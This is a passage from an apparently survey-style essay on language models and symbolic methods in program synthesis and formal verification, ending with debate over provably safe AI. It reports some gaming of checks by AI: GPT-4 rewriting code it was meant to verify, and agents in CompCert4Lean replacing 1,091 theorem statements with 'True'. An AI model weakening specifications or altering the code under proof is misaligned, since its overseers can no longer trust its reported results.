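Research topics have changed faster than the planners. The field's main conference now hosts a workshop on planning with language models, and Jendrik Seipp, who developed Scorpion, co-wrote both *LeanPlan* and the comparison with Gemini. This looks more like symbolic researchers adopting a new tool than another community displacing them.

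Companies have little financial reason to replace a working planner with a language model, but they can much more easily adopt a heuristic written in advance. Machine learning was used to choose a planner in Delfi and later to write the heuristic in LeanPlan, but in both programs a symbolic search still finds the plan. The search and its guarantees are lost only when a language model writes the whole plan itself.

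## Program synthesis

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of programs. The earliest tools worked from a formal specification, later ones often from examples, and language models work mostly from descriptions in ordinary language. Symbolic synthesizers led the field in 2014 and kept their lead until about 2020. Learned methods then took over much of everyday programming, which symbolic synthesizers had never been able to do.

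### Programs from proofs

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked how to build a circuit automatically from the mathematical properties it should have. The most influential framework after that came from Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger in 1980, according to Wright (2019), *Comparison of Syntactic and Semantic Representations of Programs in Neural Embeddings*, a master's thesis from Imperial College London. Their method, deductive synthesis, turns a proof into a program. Suppose the program must return the larger of two whole numbers, *x* and *y*. The specification is that for all *x* and *y* there is a number *z* that is at least as large as both and equal to one of them. A prover can establish this by cases. If *x* ≤ *y*, then *z* = *y* works, and otherwise *z* = *x* works. The two cases become the branches of a program, "if *x* ≤ *y* then *y*, else *x*", which is correct because the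 proof covers every pair of numbers.

Deductive synthesis could build only very small programs. Wright adds that a good logical specification can be as hard to write as the program itself.

### Guessing and checking

Many later synthesizers guess a program, then check it. In counterexample-guided synthesis, every failed guess produces an input that later guesses must handle correctly. *On Repair with Probabilistic Attribute Grammars* (2017) describes this process.

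1. Search for a program that is right on all the inputs collected so far.
2. Check it against the full specification.
3. If it passes, return it.
4. If it fails, add the input on which it failed to the collection and search again.

Suppose a synthesizer must produce a program that returns the larger of two numbers, *x* and *y*. It may use only *x*, *y*, addition and conditionals, and it tries short programs first.

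| Round | Program | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | Returns 0 when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 |
| 2 | *y* | Returns 0 when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 |
| 3 | *x* + *y* | Returns 2 when *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 |
| 4 | if *x* ≤ *y* then *y*, else *x* | No counterexample exists |

The collection starts empty, so any program fits it, and the synthesizer tries *x*. An SMT solver finds a pair of numbers, 0 and 1, on which this program violates the specification. The next program must be correct on that pair, which rules out *x* but not *y*. In the third round the synthesizer tries *x* + *y*, which fits both pairs collected so far but is wrong for almost all others. No sum fits all three pairs, so the synthesizer tries conditionals. The solver then proves that the fourth program has no counterexample, so it is correct for all whole numbers, even though the search tried it on only three pairs.

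*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes this loop as a dialogue between a "learner" and an "oracle" that answers its questions. If the number of possible programs is finite, the loop must end, because each counterexample rules out at least one. Otherwise it may run forever. The word "learner" is as misleading here as "clause learning" is in SAT solving. Machine learning usually tolerates some errors and has no formal specification, whereas this kind of synthesis must produce a program that meets its specification exactly. It also uses no parameters fitted to earlier problems, so it counts as symbolic.

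The number of candidate programs grows quickly with program size. *On Counterexample Guided Quantifier Instantiation for Synthesis in CVC4* (2015) reports that no solver in a 2014 competition could synthesize a function that returns the maximum of five numbers within an hour. It also describes a new symbolic method that performed much better on larger versions of such problems.

### FlashFill and the SyGuS competition

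FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, brought synthesis to people who cannot program. It infers a text edit from a few examples. If a user types "jan" next to "January" and "feb" next to "February", FlashFill can fill in "mar", "apr" and the rest of the column. It does this by finding a program that takes the first three letters and makes them lower case. A program that always writes "jan" would also fit the January example, so the system needs either more examples or a good way to rank the programs that fit.

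FlashFill searches for programs in a small language made for editing text. It splits the desired output into pieces, looks for ways to produce each piece, and uses hand-written rules to discard unpromising programs (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, *RobustFill*, 2017). Its ranking of programs was partly learned even before neural networks arrived. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) reports that a 2015 version learned to score known correct programs above others that fitted the same examples.

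Researchers compared more general synthesizers at the SyGuS (syntax-guided synthesis) competition, which began in 2014. In *SyGuS-Comp 2017*, Alur, Fisman and colleagues (2017) define a SyGuS problem as a logical formula that the program must satisfy and a grammar that lists the permitted programs. The example of the larger number has this form. The grammar keeps the search manageable and can stop a synthesizer from simply using a built-in "max" function.

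Five synthesizers entered the SyGuS-Comp competition in 2014, and the winner, Enumerative, solved 126 of the 241 problems (*SyGuS-Comp 2016*, 2016). In 2018, CVC4, an SMT solver that can also synthesize programs, solved 85 of 88 problems about arithmetic with conditionals and 724 of 750 that required inferring operations on strings of bits from examples (*SyGuS-Comp 2018*, 2019). The problems changed between 2014 and 2018, so these scores do not measure the exact rate of progress. But symbolic synthesizers were clearly still improving while neural networks were taking over image recognition and translation.

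### DeepCoder and RobustFill

DeepCoder, from Cambridge and Microsoft Research, used a neural network to guide a symbolic search. Its programs were short sequences of operations on lists of numbers. In one example, the input is a list of twelve positive and negative numbers, and the output is −12, −20, −32, −36, −68. The outputs are all negative, divisible by 4 and in decreasing order, so a person might guess that the program keeps the negative numbers, multiplies them by 4 and sorts them. The network learned to make similar guesses, giving each of 34 functions a probability of appearing in the program.

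The search then tried the most probable functions first and added others only if it failed. Five steps allow about 45 million sequences if each can use any of 34 functions, but only 100,000 if each is limited to ten. If the network ranks a needed function too low, the search can still find the solution because it eventually adds that function.

Balog and colleagues tested DeepCoder on 500 three-step programs. To solve 60% of them, one search method needed a time limit of 861 milliseconds per problem without the network and 27 milliseconds with it. They also tried a network that wrote the whole program by itself, but it was competitive with the other methods only on programs of one or two steps. They said DeepCoder could solve only the simplest problems from programming contests.

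Longer programs remained hard to synthesize. *Automatic Program Synthesis of Long Programs with a Learned Garbage Collector* (2018) reports that a reimplementation of DeepCoder solved 63% of test problems with programs of length 5 but only 2% at length 14. Another reimplementation, in *Program Synthesis using Conflict-Driven Learning* (2017), solved 32% of a different set of list problems, whose programs had at least five components.

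RobustFill made the network write the program itself. Devlin and colleagues trained the network on millions of random text-editing programs, then tested it on 205 real tasks from Excel spreadsheets. For each task, it was given four examples and had to produce exactly the right output for six more.

| System | Tasks solved, clean examples | Tasks solved, examples with typing errors |
|---|---|---|
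| Previous best neural system | 34% | not reported |
| RobustFill | 92% | 80% |
| FlashFill in Excel | 92% | 6% |

The tie on clean examples overstates FlashFill's ability, because its developers had built it using the same set of tasks. Typing errors ruined its results because it looks for programs that match the examples exactly. A single typo, such as "Jhn" for "John", may leave it with no sensible program to find. Devlin and colleagues added the errors artificially, but people do make such mistakes in spreadsheets, so the learned method's ability to tolerate them was a real advantage.

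RobustFill still depended on search and checking. For its best result, it kept up to 1,000 candidate programs and ran them on the examples to discard those that gave wrong answers. When the network produced only one program, that program fitted the examples only about half the time. Devlin and colleagues also trained a similar network to write the edited text directly, without a program. It solved 53% of the tasks, while a comparable network that wrote programs and could check 100 of them solved 81%.

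### How the field looked before Codex

These results did not convince people that learning had overtaken symbolic synthesis. Kant wrote in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (February 2018) that neural synthesis was far from being "even competitive with most existing methods". He expected methods combining the two to do best, because symbolic methods can guarantee correct results and neural networks are better at learning. He also thought it would probably be several decades before programs could write, debug and translate code without human effort.

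In a thesis dated August 2019 and put online in January 2020, Wright also judged that formal methods still performed best. He noted that many departments had moved program synthesis out of AI and into groups working on formal methods and programming languages. A count of AI papers from this period would therefore miss much of the symbolic work. Kant's review and Wright's thesis are modest sources, but the test results support their view of the field.

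### Codex and AlphaCode

The turning point came in 2021, when OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model trained on a huge amount of public code. Mark Chen and colleagues tested it on 164 small programming problems handwritten for the purpose. Each problem described a Python function in words, and the model had to write code that passed a set of tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt. When it wrote 100 programs per problem, at least one passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model trained mainly on ordinary text, solved none.

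DeepMind's AlphaCode followed in 2022. Yujia Li and colleagues tested it on recent contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and estimated that it would have ranked in the top 54.3% of participants on average, near the middle. Six years earlier, DeepCoder had managed only the simplest contest problems. For each problem, AlphaCode wrote an enormous number of programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem's description, grouped the rest by behaviour, and submitted at most ten.

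Language models now write much of the code at the companies that build them. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Both companies sell coding models and produced these figures themselves. The figures also don't measure how much of the work AI does, since people still decide what to build and review at least some of the code. Even so, the increase at Anthropic took little more than a year, faster than any other change in deployed systems described so far.

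The newest models can also write large programs with little help. In one well-documented case, Green and colleagues' agents wrote specialised SAT solvers from scratch.

### A different task

Codex and its successors perform a different task from symbolic synthesizers. A coding model takes a description in words and returns a program that may or may not do what the user wanted. A symbolic synthesizer needs a specification or examples, and any program it returns meets them.

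If a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the larger of two numbers and tests the answer only on the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), the wrong program *x* + *y* would pass both tests. A good model is unlikely to make this mistake, but it could make a similar one in a more complicated program, and a few tests might not reveal it. In counterexample-guided synthesis, the solver would find the error, but only if someone had first written the specification.

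This difference makes scores hard to compare. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests how well language models turn questions into programs in Datalog, a logic-based language for querying data, and also tests three symbolic synthesizers on the tasks. The models received the structure of the data and a question in words, while the symbolic tools received only example inputs and outputs. *DatalogBench* therefore warns that the results compare "specifications rather than systems", and that a better score for a symbolic tool would not prove that its search was better.

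### Language models on symbolic problems

A fairer comparison gives both kinds of system the same formal specification, as Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) did for four kinds of problem in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* They gave GPT-5 one attempt per problem and let Qwen, a much smaller open model, retry until it succeeded or ran out of time. Separate programs checked the answers. The time limit was 10 minutes per problem, except for recursive functions, which had 15.

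| Problem | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyGuS | 137 | 143 | 96 | 148 |
| Reactive synthesis | 396 | 229 | 50 | 433 |
| Parts of distributed protocols | 140 | 136 | 102 | 171 |
| Recursive functions | 41 | 41 | 39 | 42 |

On the SyGuS problems, GPT-5 narrowly beat cvc5, the successor to CVC4. It solved 10 problems that cvc5 could not, while cvc5 solved 4 that neither model could. But cvc5 was faster, averaging 1.8 seconds per solved problem on ordinary processors, while GPT-5 averaged 28.7 seconds on far more powerful hardware. The lead of six problems means little, because the problems came from the public collection that cvc5's developers use to test it. GPT-5 may have seen them in training, and the developers could have tuned cvc5 to solve them.

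Reactive synthesis was much harder for the models. The task is to build a controller that responds correctly to every possible sequence of inputs, however long. GPT-5 solved 150 of these problems when it had to write its answer as a circuit, and 229 in a more readable format. In the readable format, it reached its text limit in 72 cases, made syntax errors in 51 and gave a wrong answer in 40, and the checker timed out on the other 41. A higher text limit or several attempts would probably have helped. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do considerably better.

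Models have a related problem with unfamiliar programming languages. *Narcissus* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) points out that a spreadsheet can run only the formulas it supports, and that models often use common functions that a small special-purpose language lacks. On 70 text-editing problems from the SyGuS collection, programs sampled from GPT-4o solved 31%. *HYSYNTH* (2024), the source of those programs, reported that direct sampling solved at most five problems in each collection it tested. The two papers presumably counted solutions differently, so neither figure precisely measures what the model could do. GPT-4o is also now an old model.

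Narcissus uses such programs only as hints. Its symbolic search prioritizes constructions that the model's programs used in the same context, but does not rule out others. With GPT-4o's programs as hints, it solved an average of 51.4 of the 70 problems. The model's own programs solved about 1% of another 587 problems, which were about strings of bits. The guided search solved 350 of these, compared with 302 without guidance.

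*Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) combines the two methods more closely. Its search uses a small language model at each step and abandons a program as soon as no ending could make it correct. Suppose a function must insert a number into a list, and the program begins "if the list is empty, return the empty list". The result for an empty list will lack the new number whatever comes next, so the search abandons that program. This hybrid solved 30 of 32 problems, while the best version without a language model solved 22 and the model alone solved none. A theorem prover automatically proved 17 of the 30 programs correct, and the researchers proved the other 13 by hand.

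Small models can still be useful for such problems, despite the model's score of zero. Qwen solved 39 of 42 similar problems in the earlier comparison, where it received partly written programs and could try repeatedly. Egolf and Tripakis's hybrid is meant for people who want to run a small model on their own computers, and they say they did not set out to compete with the largest models.

### From synthesizers to coding agents

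When a learned method first clearly beat symbolic ones in tests depends on the task. On the SyGuS problems, GPT-5's narrow lead is too uncertain to count as a clear win, and the competition that could have settled the question was last held in 2019. In reactive synthesis, the symbolic tool was still far ahead. For programs described in words, there was no strong symbolic method for Codex to beat, so the three-year standard for an abrupt displacement does not really apply.

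These papers offer only indirect evidence, since none of them counts how much of the field's output uses each method. As in planning, some researchers who build symbolic synthesizers now use language models to guide the synthesizers. Stavros Tripakis, for example, worked on both the comparison with GPT-5 and the hybrid that solved 30 problems.

Deployment has changed the most. Coding models have become everyday tools for programmers, whereas synthesizers that need formal specifications never became part of ordinary programming. The models have mainly taken over work from people rather than from symbolic tools, as learned provers did in proof assistants. FlashFill is a partial exception, because it had already automated a narrow kind of programming with symbolic methods.

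The learned component has gone from predicting which functions a program is likely to use, as in DeepCoder, to writing the whole program, as in Codex. But coding agents still check whether their programs work with compilers and test suites, which follow rules that people wrote.

Machine learning had not replaced symbolic methods in program synthesis by 2014, when a symbolic search won the first SyGuS competition but solved barely half the problems. The field may have been "ripe for transformation", but Codex arrived seven years later and transformed a different task, writing code from natural-language descriptions. Language models had already begun to write useful code when Tegmark extended the forecast to program synthesis in 2023. But they did not guarantee that the code met a specification, and the plan for provably safe systems requires programs that come with a proof.

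## Formal verification of software and hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro cared about theorem proving mainly because they wanted AI to verify software. Verification starts with a specification and the code. The next step is to find invariants, which are facts that stay true however often a loop runs, and lemmas, which are smaller statements that help to prove a large one. A verifier then works out which logical conditions must hold, a solver or a proof script proves them, and a checker confirms the result. In 2014 people supplied the specification, the code and most of the invariants and lemmas, while symbolic programs did much of the rest. Language models can now do a large part of the work that people did then.

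### A loop in Dafny

Microsoft developed Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Amazon now supports it. This Dafny program squares a number by adding odd numbers, as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

```
method Square(n: int) returns (r: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures r == n * n
{
  r := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant r == i * i
  {
    r := r + 2 * i + 1;
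    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" and "ensures" lines specify that if *n* is not negative, the result must be *n*². The "invariant" lines are hints for the verifier. Dafny needs them because the loop can run any number of times, so Dafny cannot try every case. It treats the invariants as the only known facts about the loop and generates three main conditions.

1. The invariants hold before the loop starts. With *i* = 0 and *r* = 0, this means 0 ≤ 0 ≤ *n* and 0 = 0 × 0.
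2. Each pass through the loop preserves them. If 0 ≤ *i* < *n* and *r* = *i*², then 0 ≤ *i* + 1 ≤ *n* and *r* + 2*i* + 1 = (*i* + 1)².
3. They give the right answer at the end. If *i* ≤ *n* and *r* = *i*², and *i* is no longer less than *n*, then *r* = *n*².

Dafny must also prove that the loop ends. It usually does this automatically. Here, it uses the fact that *n* − *i* decreases with every pass and cannot fall below zero.

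Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language called Boogie and sends the conditions to the SMT solver Z3 (Erfan, Chowdhury et al., 2026, *From Natural Language to Verified Code*). For each condition, Z3 looks for numbers that would make it false. A counterexample to the third condition would need *i* ≤ *n*, *i* ≥ *n*, *r* = *i*² and *r* ≠ *n*². The first two requirements mean that *i* = *n*, so *r* = *n*², which contradicts the last requirement. No such numbers exist, so the condition holds.

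If the programmer forgets the invariant *i* ≤ *n*, Z3 finds a counterexample to the third condition: *n* = 2, *i* = 3 and *r* = 9. The program never reaches this state, because the loop stops at *i* = 2, but Dafny can't rule it out without the invariant, so it rejects a correct program. A language model can read the error message and suggest the missing line. As in SAT solving, a bad suggestion only wastes time, provided the model doesn't change the specification or the checks.

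### What verification costs by hand

The best-known example of verification by hand is seL4, the operating-system kernel that Tegmark and Omohundro cited. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that it has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly. The proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, is roughly 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for every line of C. It links an abstract description of the kernel to a more detailed one, and links the detailed description to the C code.

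The seL4 team spent about 20 person-years on verification, with 11 on the proof itself and about 9 on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Zhang and colleagues cite the total, while Erfan and colleagues cite only the 11 for the proof.

CompCert, a verified compiler that turns C programs into machine code, also required a lot of work. Its first verified version had 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years, according to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

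Smaller programs can take much less effort to verify. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) covers ten algorithms and data structures. Their specifications and proof hints were about 1.14 times as long as the ordinary code and its tests. But it was hard to predict how much work the hints would take, so a verification project can be hard to plan even when the average ratio is low.

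### How chips are verified

Chip makers adopted symbolic verification long before language models existed, partly because they cannot easily repair a circuit after selling it. In 1994 an error in the division unit of Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. Intel later replaced much of the testing with formal proof for the part of its Core i7 processor that carries out instructions.

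The main technique, model checking, determines whether a circuit can ever reach a forbidden state. Suppose a circuit stores a number from 0 to 7 in three bits. The number starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each clock tick, except that it returns to 0 after 2 and after 7. The circuit's designer wants to show that the number never reaches 5.

Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, describes a circuit's behavior over a fixed number of ticks, say ten, in one formula for a SAT solver. The formula has three true/false variables for each moment, rules that connect each moment to the next, and the condition that the number is 5 at some point. A solution would show step by step how the circuit fails. Here the formula has no solution, so the circuit is safe for ten ticks, but this does not rule out a failure on the eleventh.

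Proving that a property always holds requires an invariant, as in the Dafny loop. "The number is not 5" is true but too weak, because a circuit at 4 would move to 5, and nothing yet rules out 4. IC3, a method that Aaron Bradley published in 2011, works backwards from such failures. It uses a SAT solver to find that 4 leads to 5, so it tries to rule out 4. It then finds that 3 leads to 4, so it tries to rule out 3. No state leads to 3, because the circuit goes from 2 back to 0. So "the number is never 3, 4 or 5" is true at the start and stays true at every tick, which completes the proof.

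Real circuits have far too many states to exclude one by one, so IC3 generalises each failure into a clause that excludes many states at once. It finds these clauses by deduction, as a SAT solver does. rIC3, which won the 2024 Hardware Model Checking Competition, still uses this method. A symbolic program had therefore automated the search for invariants in chips well before language models could attempt it.

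### The software verification contest

SV-COMP, a yearly contest that began in 2012, tests fully automatic verifiers, mostly on C programs. A typical task is to decide whether a program can ever reach a line marked as an error. A verifier earns 2 points for a correct proof and loses 32 for wrongly declaring a program safe. A tool that guessed "safe" would have to be right more than 94% of the time to gain anything, so the scoring strongly favours methods that can justify their answers.

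Ultimate Automizer and CPAchecker have each won the overall ranking repeatedly, and both are symbolic. Ultimate Automizer picks a path through the program that ends in an error and uses an SMT solver to check whether any input could make the program follow it. If none could, it finds the reason, excludes other paths that are impossible for the same reason, and picks another. CPAchecker combines several analyses and uses hand-written rules to choose between them.

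Learning has played a small part in the contest. PeSCo, which finished near the top in 2019, used a trained model to predict the best order for running CPAchecker's analyses. Symbolic programs did the verification itself, just as they did the planning in Delfi.

### Filling in the hints

Research on learning for verification was scattered until recently. In a 2024 mapping study, Sebastian Stock, Jannik Dunkelau and Atif Mashkoor collected 189 publications from 2019 to 2023 that applied AI to formal methods. Theorem proving received most of the attention, and the field lacked standard benchmarks.

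Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) tried to supply one with *DafnyBench*. They collected 782 verified Dafny programs, mostly from GitHub, and deleted the invariants and assertions. For the squaring program, for example, a model would receive everything except the two "invariant" lines. The model had ten attempts to restore enough hints for Dafny to accept the program, and saw the error messages after each failure. It could not change the specification or switch off the verifier.

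Claude 3 Opus did best, succeeding on 67.8% of the programs. Dafny could verify 26.9% of the programs without hints, so if the model also passed all of these, it solved about 56% of those that needed hints. The success rate fell as programs grew longer, and the best models gained little after about the fifth attempt.

Tegmark reported the rise from 68% to 96% on DafnyBench, a test he helped develop. According to *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the 68% is the score of the best single model in 2024, but the 96% counts every program that at least one of several models solved in 2025. The best single model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89%. By the same estimate as before, it solved about 85% of the programs that needed hints. This is still rapid progress, although many of the programs had been public since 2023 and may have been in the newer models' training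 data.

A similar task exists for Verus, a verifier for the widely used language Rust. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that imitates how experts work. A language model first drafts the loop invariants, then checks them for common mistakes using several specialised prompts. Finally, the system reads the verifier's errors, picks one, and calls one of about ten agents, each for a particular type of error.

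One of their programs counts the digits in a piece of text and needs the easily overlooked invariant that the count never exceeds the number of characters already read. Rust stores numbers in a fixed amount of space, so without this invariant Verus cannot rule out that the count becomes too large to store.

AutoVerus proved 137 of 150 small programs correct, while GPT-4o with a single detailed prompt and a larger budget proved 67. AutoVerus used the same kind of model, so the improvement came from the procedure around it and from Verus's feedback. GPT-4 tended to rewrite the code it was supposed to prove correct, so Yang and colleagues used a separate program to compare the code before and after and discard answers that had changed it.

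### Writing the code and the proof

In a harder task, which Bursuc and colleagues call "vericoding", the model receives only a formal specification and must write both the program and the proof. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, including some that language models translated from one language to another. In one task, the program must add two numbers stored as lists of bits, and the specification requires the value of the result to equal the sum of the two values.

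Nine models without special training had five attempts on most tasks. In his 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The benchmark results confirm these figures, but they combine all nine models' results.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
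| Verus, for Rust | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The symbolic tools explain part of the difference between the languages. In Dafny, the SMT solver fills in most of the reasoning and the model supplies hints, while in Lean the model has to direct the proof with tactics. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the models were trained on Lean proofs about mathematics rather than code. Tasks with long lists of bits were much harder than average. In Dafny, 48% of them were solved by at least one model, compared with only 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

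The models usually had little trouble writing a program, and most failures were in the proofs. Typical solutions were under 100 lines long. These models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what newer ones can do with a larger budget and better tools.

Erfan and colleagues had seven open models write the specification as well as the program for 11 problems described in ordinary language. Given only the description, five of the seven models solved none. Results improved greatly when the models also received the program's first line, with its inputs and outputs, and could use Dafny's error messages to repair their answers. GPT-OSS 120B went from none to 9 problems, and Gemma 4-31B did best, with 10. With so few problems, one more success raises a score by nine percentage points.

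### From single functions to whole systems

A large system is harder to verify than the same number of lines in separate small programs, because each proof depends on definitions and lemmas elsewhere in the system. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 proof steps from the seL4 kernel, each paired with an explanation. The model then proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems kept out of its training. The previous best result was 27.06%, by GPT-4, but on a different selection of 340 theorems. The new model was also given relevant definitions and lemmas from the project, and it did not have to decide which theorems the kernel's proof needed.

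*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes another system for seL4, a hybrid in which a trained model proposes each proof step and hand-written rules repair errors in it before the search continues.

Rust projects had a similar success rate in early 2026. *KVerus* (2026) describes a tool that looks up lemmas and dependencies across a project before asking a model for a proof. The tool succeeded on 51.0% of tasks taken from whole projects. In CortenMM, a memory manager for an operating system, it verified 23 functions and wrote 21% of the proof code. Programs that do several things at once are also hard to verify, because an error may appear only when two processes interleave in a particular way. According to *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark of 75 short tasks and 17 full modules, earlier Verus tests barely covered such programs.

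More capable agents soon completed entire projects. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports that an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 318 theorems in a library where earlier language-model provers proved barely one in eight. The paper concludes that the model can write proofs for advanced verified software fully automatically. However, the library, reglang, formalizes the mathematical theory of regular languages and is not a program that people run. Its human-written proofs are also public, so the model may have seen them in training.

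*CompCert4Lean* describes how one person directed many agents to move the core of CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean. The agents closed all 4,908 proof obligations in about six weeks, and only three of the person's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. CompCert originally took three person-years, but comparing the two overstates what the agents achieved, because they had the finished definitions, statements and proofs to follow. They still couldn't copy the proofs line by line, since Rocq and Lean have different tactics, libraries and logical details.

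In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced the most ambitious result so far, that its system AlphaProof Code had verified libsignal, the library that performs encryption for the messaging service Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains that the proof covers the compiled instructions that a processor executes, so nobody has to trust the compiler. AI agents first described in Lean how the processor, its memory and the operating system behave. People and agents then wrote the specifications, and the agents proved that the instructions satisfy them, in about 6.5 million lines of proof.

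The researchers told ETV Bharat that the work took four weeks, compared with years for a team of experts (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation helped and that DeepMind did not disclose the cost. So the four weeks don't show what another team would need to verify an unfamiliar program.

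A more ordinary project gives a better idea of the savings. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes an AI-assisted proof about the borrow checker of the programming language Move. A borrow checker makes sure that two parts of a program do not interfere with the same data. The proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. If the estimate is right, AI cut the time by a factor of about four or five.

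Companies have started to use these methods on software that people depend on. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company uses Lean and AI agents to verify new code for its main cryptographic library. Metz reports that startups such as &Truth, whose co-founder Clark Barrett is a leading researcher on SMT solvers, hope to reduce verification time from years to hours or days.

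In all these projects, the learned part took over work that people had been doing, as it had in proof assistants. SMT solvers still prove the verification conditions in Dafny and Verus, and Lean still checks the proofs about CompCert and Signal. In fully automatic verification, a learned method would have to beat a symbolic one, and no comparable upset has yet happened in SV-COMP or the chip contests.

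### Proving the wrong thing

A verifier can only compare a program with its specification. If the "ensures" line of the squaring program required only that *r* be at least 0, a program that always returned 0 would pass. Erfan and colleagues call this vacuous verification, and to detect it they also ran the verified programs on public test cases with known answers.

The problem is common when language models write or translate specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. By this estimate, roughly a quarter of the successes proved something other than what the benchmark's designers intended.

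In a more extreme case, the first audit of *CompCert4Lean* found that the agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. The translated files still compiled. Wang and colleagues caught the error early because they had separate agents compare every definition and statement with the original before work on the proofs began. Even after the repairs, they had no formal proof that the Lean and Rocq versions mean the same thing, so they relied on further audits and on tests, in which both compilers produced identical intermediate code for more than 18,000 programs.

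CompCert had an existing specification to copy, but for Signal the DeepMind team had to decide what security means. The team says it spent most of its effort on specifications rather than proofs. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, readers have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the desired properties and describe the machine. This is only 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but three times the length of seL4's C code.

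The team tested these specifications by reintroducing two previously fixed bugs. In both cases the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications are strong enough to detect those bugs, but the test cannot reveal a kind of attack that nobody thought to specify.

Writing good specifications still takes time, even for small programs. Erfan and colleagues spent about 350 hours writing and agreeing on 60 verified Dafny programs, or nearly six hours each. DafnyBench and the vericoding benchmark supply the specification, so high scores on them don't show that a model could turn a company's informal description of its software into the right theorem.

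### When the program or the prover changes

Software changes constantly, and a small change can break many proofs. Proofs can also fail when the program stays the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Quentin Ochem of AdaCore, a company that sells verification tools, reports that the latest version of the prover can no longer verify a piece of code for moving data in memory, though the code is still correct and he had proved it seven years earlier. The prover's search rules had changed, so some of the old hints no longer worked.

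Ochem knew how to repair the proof but did not have the several days it would take, so he gave the job to an AI agent. He found this effective, partly because the code already contained detailed specifications and explanations of why it was correct. As a vendor, he has an interest in making verification look practical.

Wang and colleagues ran a stronger test, giving GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make CompCert produce faster programs while preserving the compiler's correctness theorem, so the agent had to update the proofs along with the code. Working in Lean, it built 106 versions that passed all the proofs, and test programs compiled with the best version ran 11.7% faster than with the original compiler. In Rocq, it built 40 versions and gained 2.3%. With one trial in each language, the comparison between Lean and Rocq is weak. But in both cases an agent changed a large verified program and repaired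 its proofs within a day. The work of repairing proofs used to be one of the main reasons not to verify software that changes often.

### From verified code to safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that AI will automate proofs about code and that such proofs will make powerful AI safe in the world. The work on CompCert and Signal supports the first claim well, at least for programs that experts have already studied closely. Faster proofs are much weaker evidence for the second claim.

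Tegmark proposes combining machine learning with formal verification by not deploying the most powerful neural networks at all. People would use a network to discover an algorithm, have it write the algorithm as ordinary software with a proof, and run only the software. He compares this to asking a brilliant engineer to write the program that steers a rocket instead of putting the engineer in the pilot's seat. The plan requires networks that can express what they know as code. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can express a larger share of their knowledge, but the only evidence he offers in the talk is that people can write code and cats cannot.

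The engineer Andrew Dickson challenged the second claim in an August 2024 LessWrong essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can only be as good as the model of the world it relies on. For example, to prove that a DNA-printing machine will never make a dangerous virus, someone would have to define "dangerous virus" formally, and nobody can reliably predict what a virus will do in a human body from its sequence alone. A proof would also need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Dickson doubted that people could produce good enough models or measurements for the threats that matter most, or that AI would help enough before it became dangerous itself.

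Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, was also sceptical about extending proofs from software to physical devices. Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber had suggested, among other projects, a mechanical lock that provably nobody could pick. A proof about such a lock would assume that its parts have certain shapes and stay rigid, and a worn pin or a burglar with a drill could violate those assumptions.

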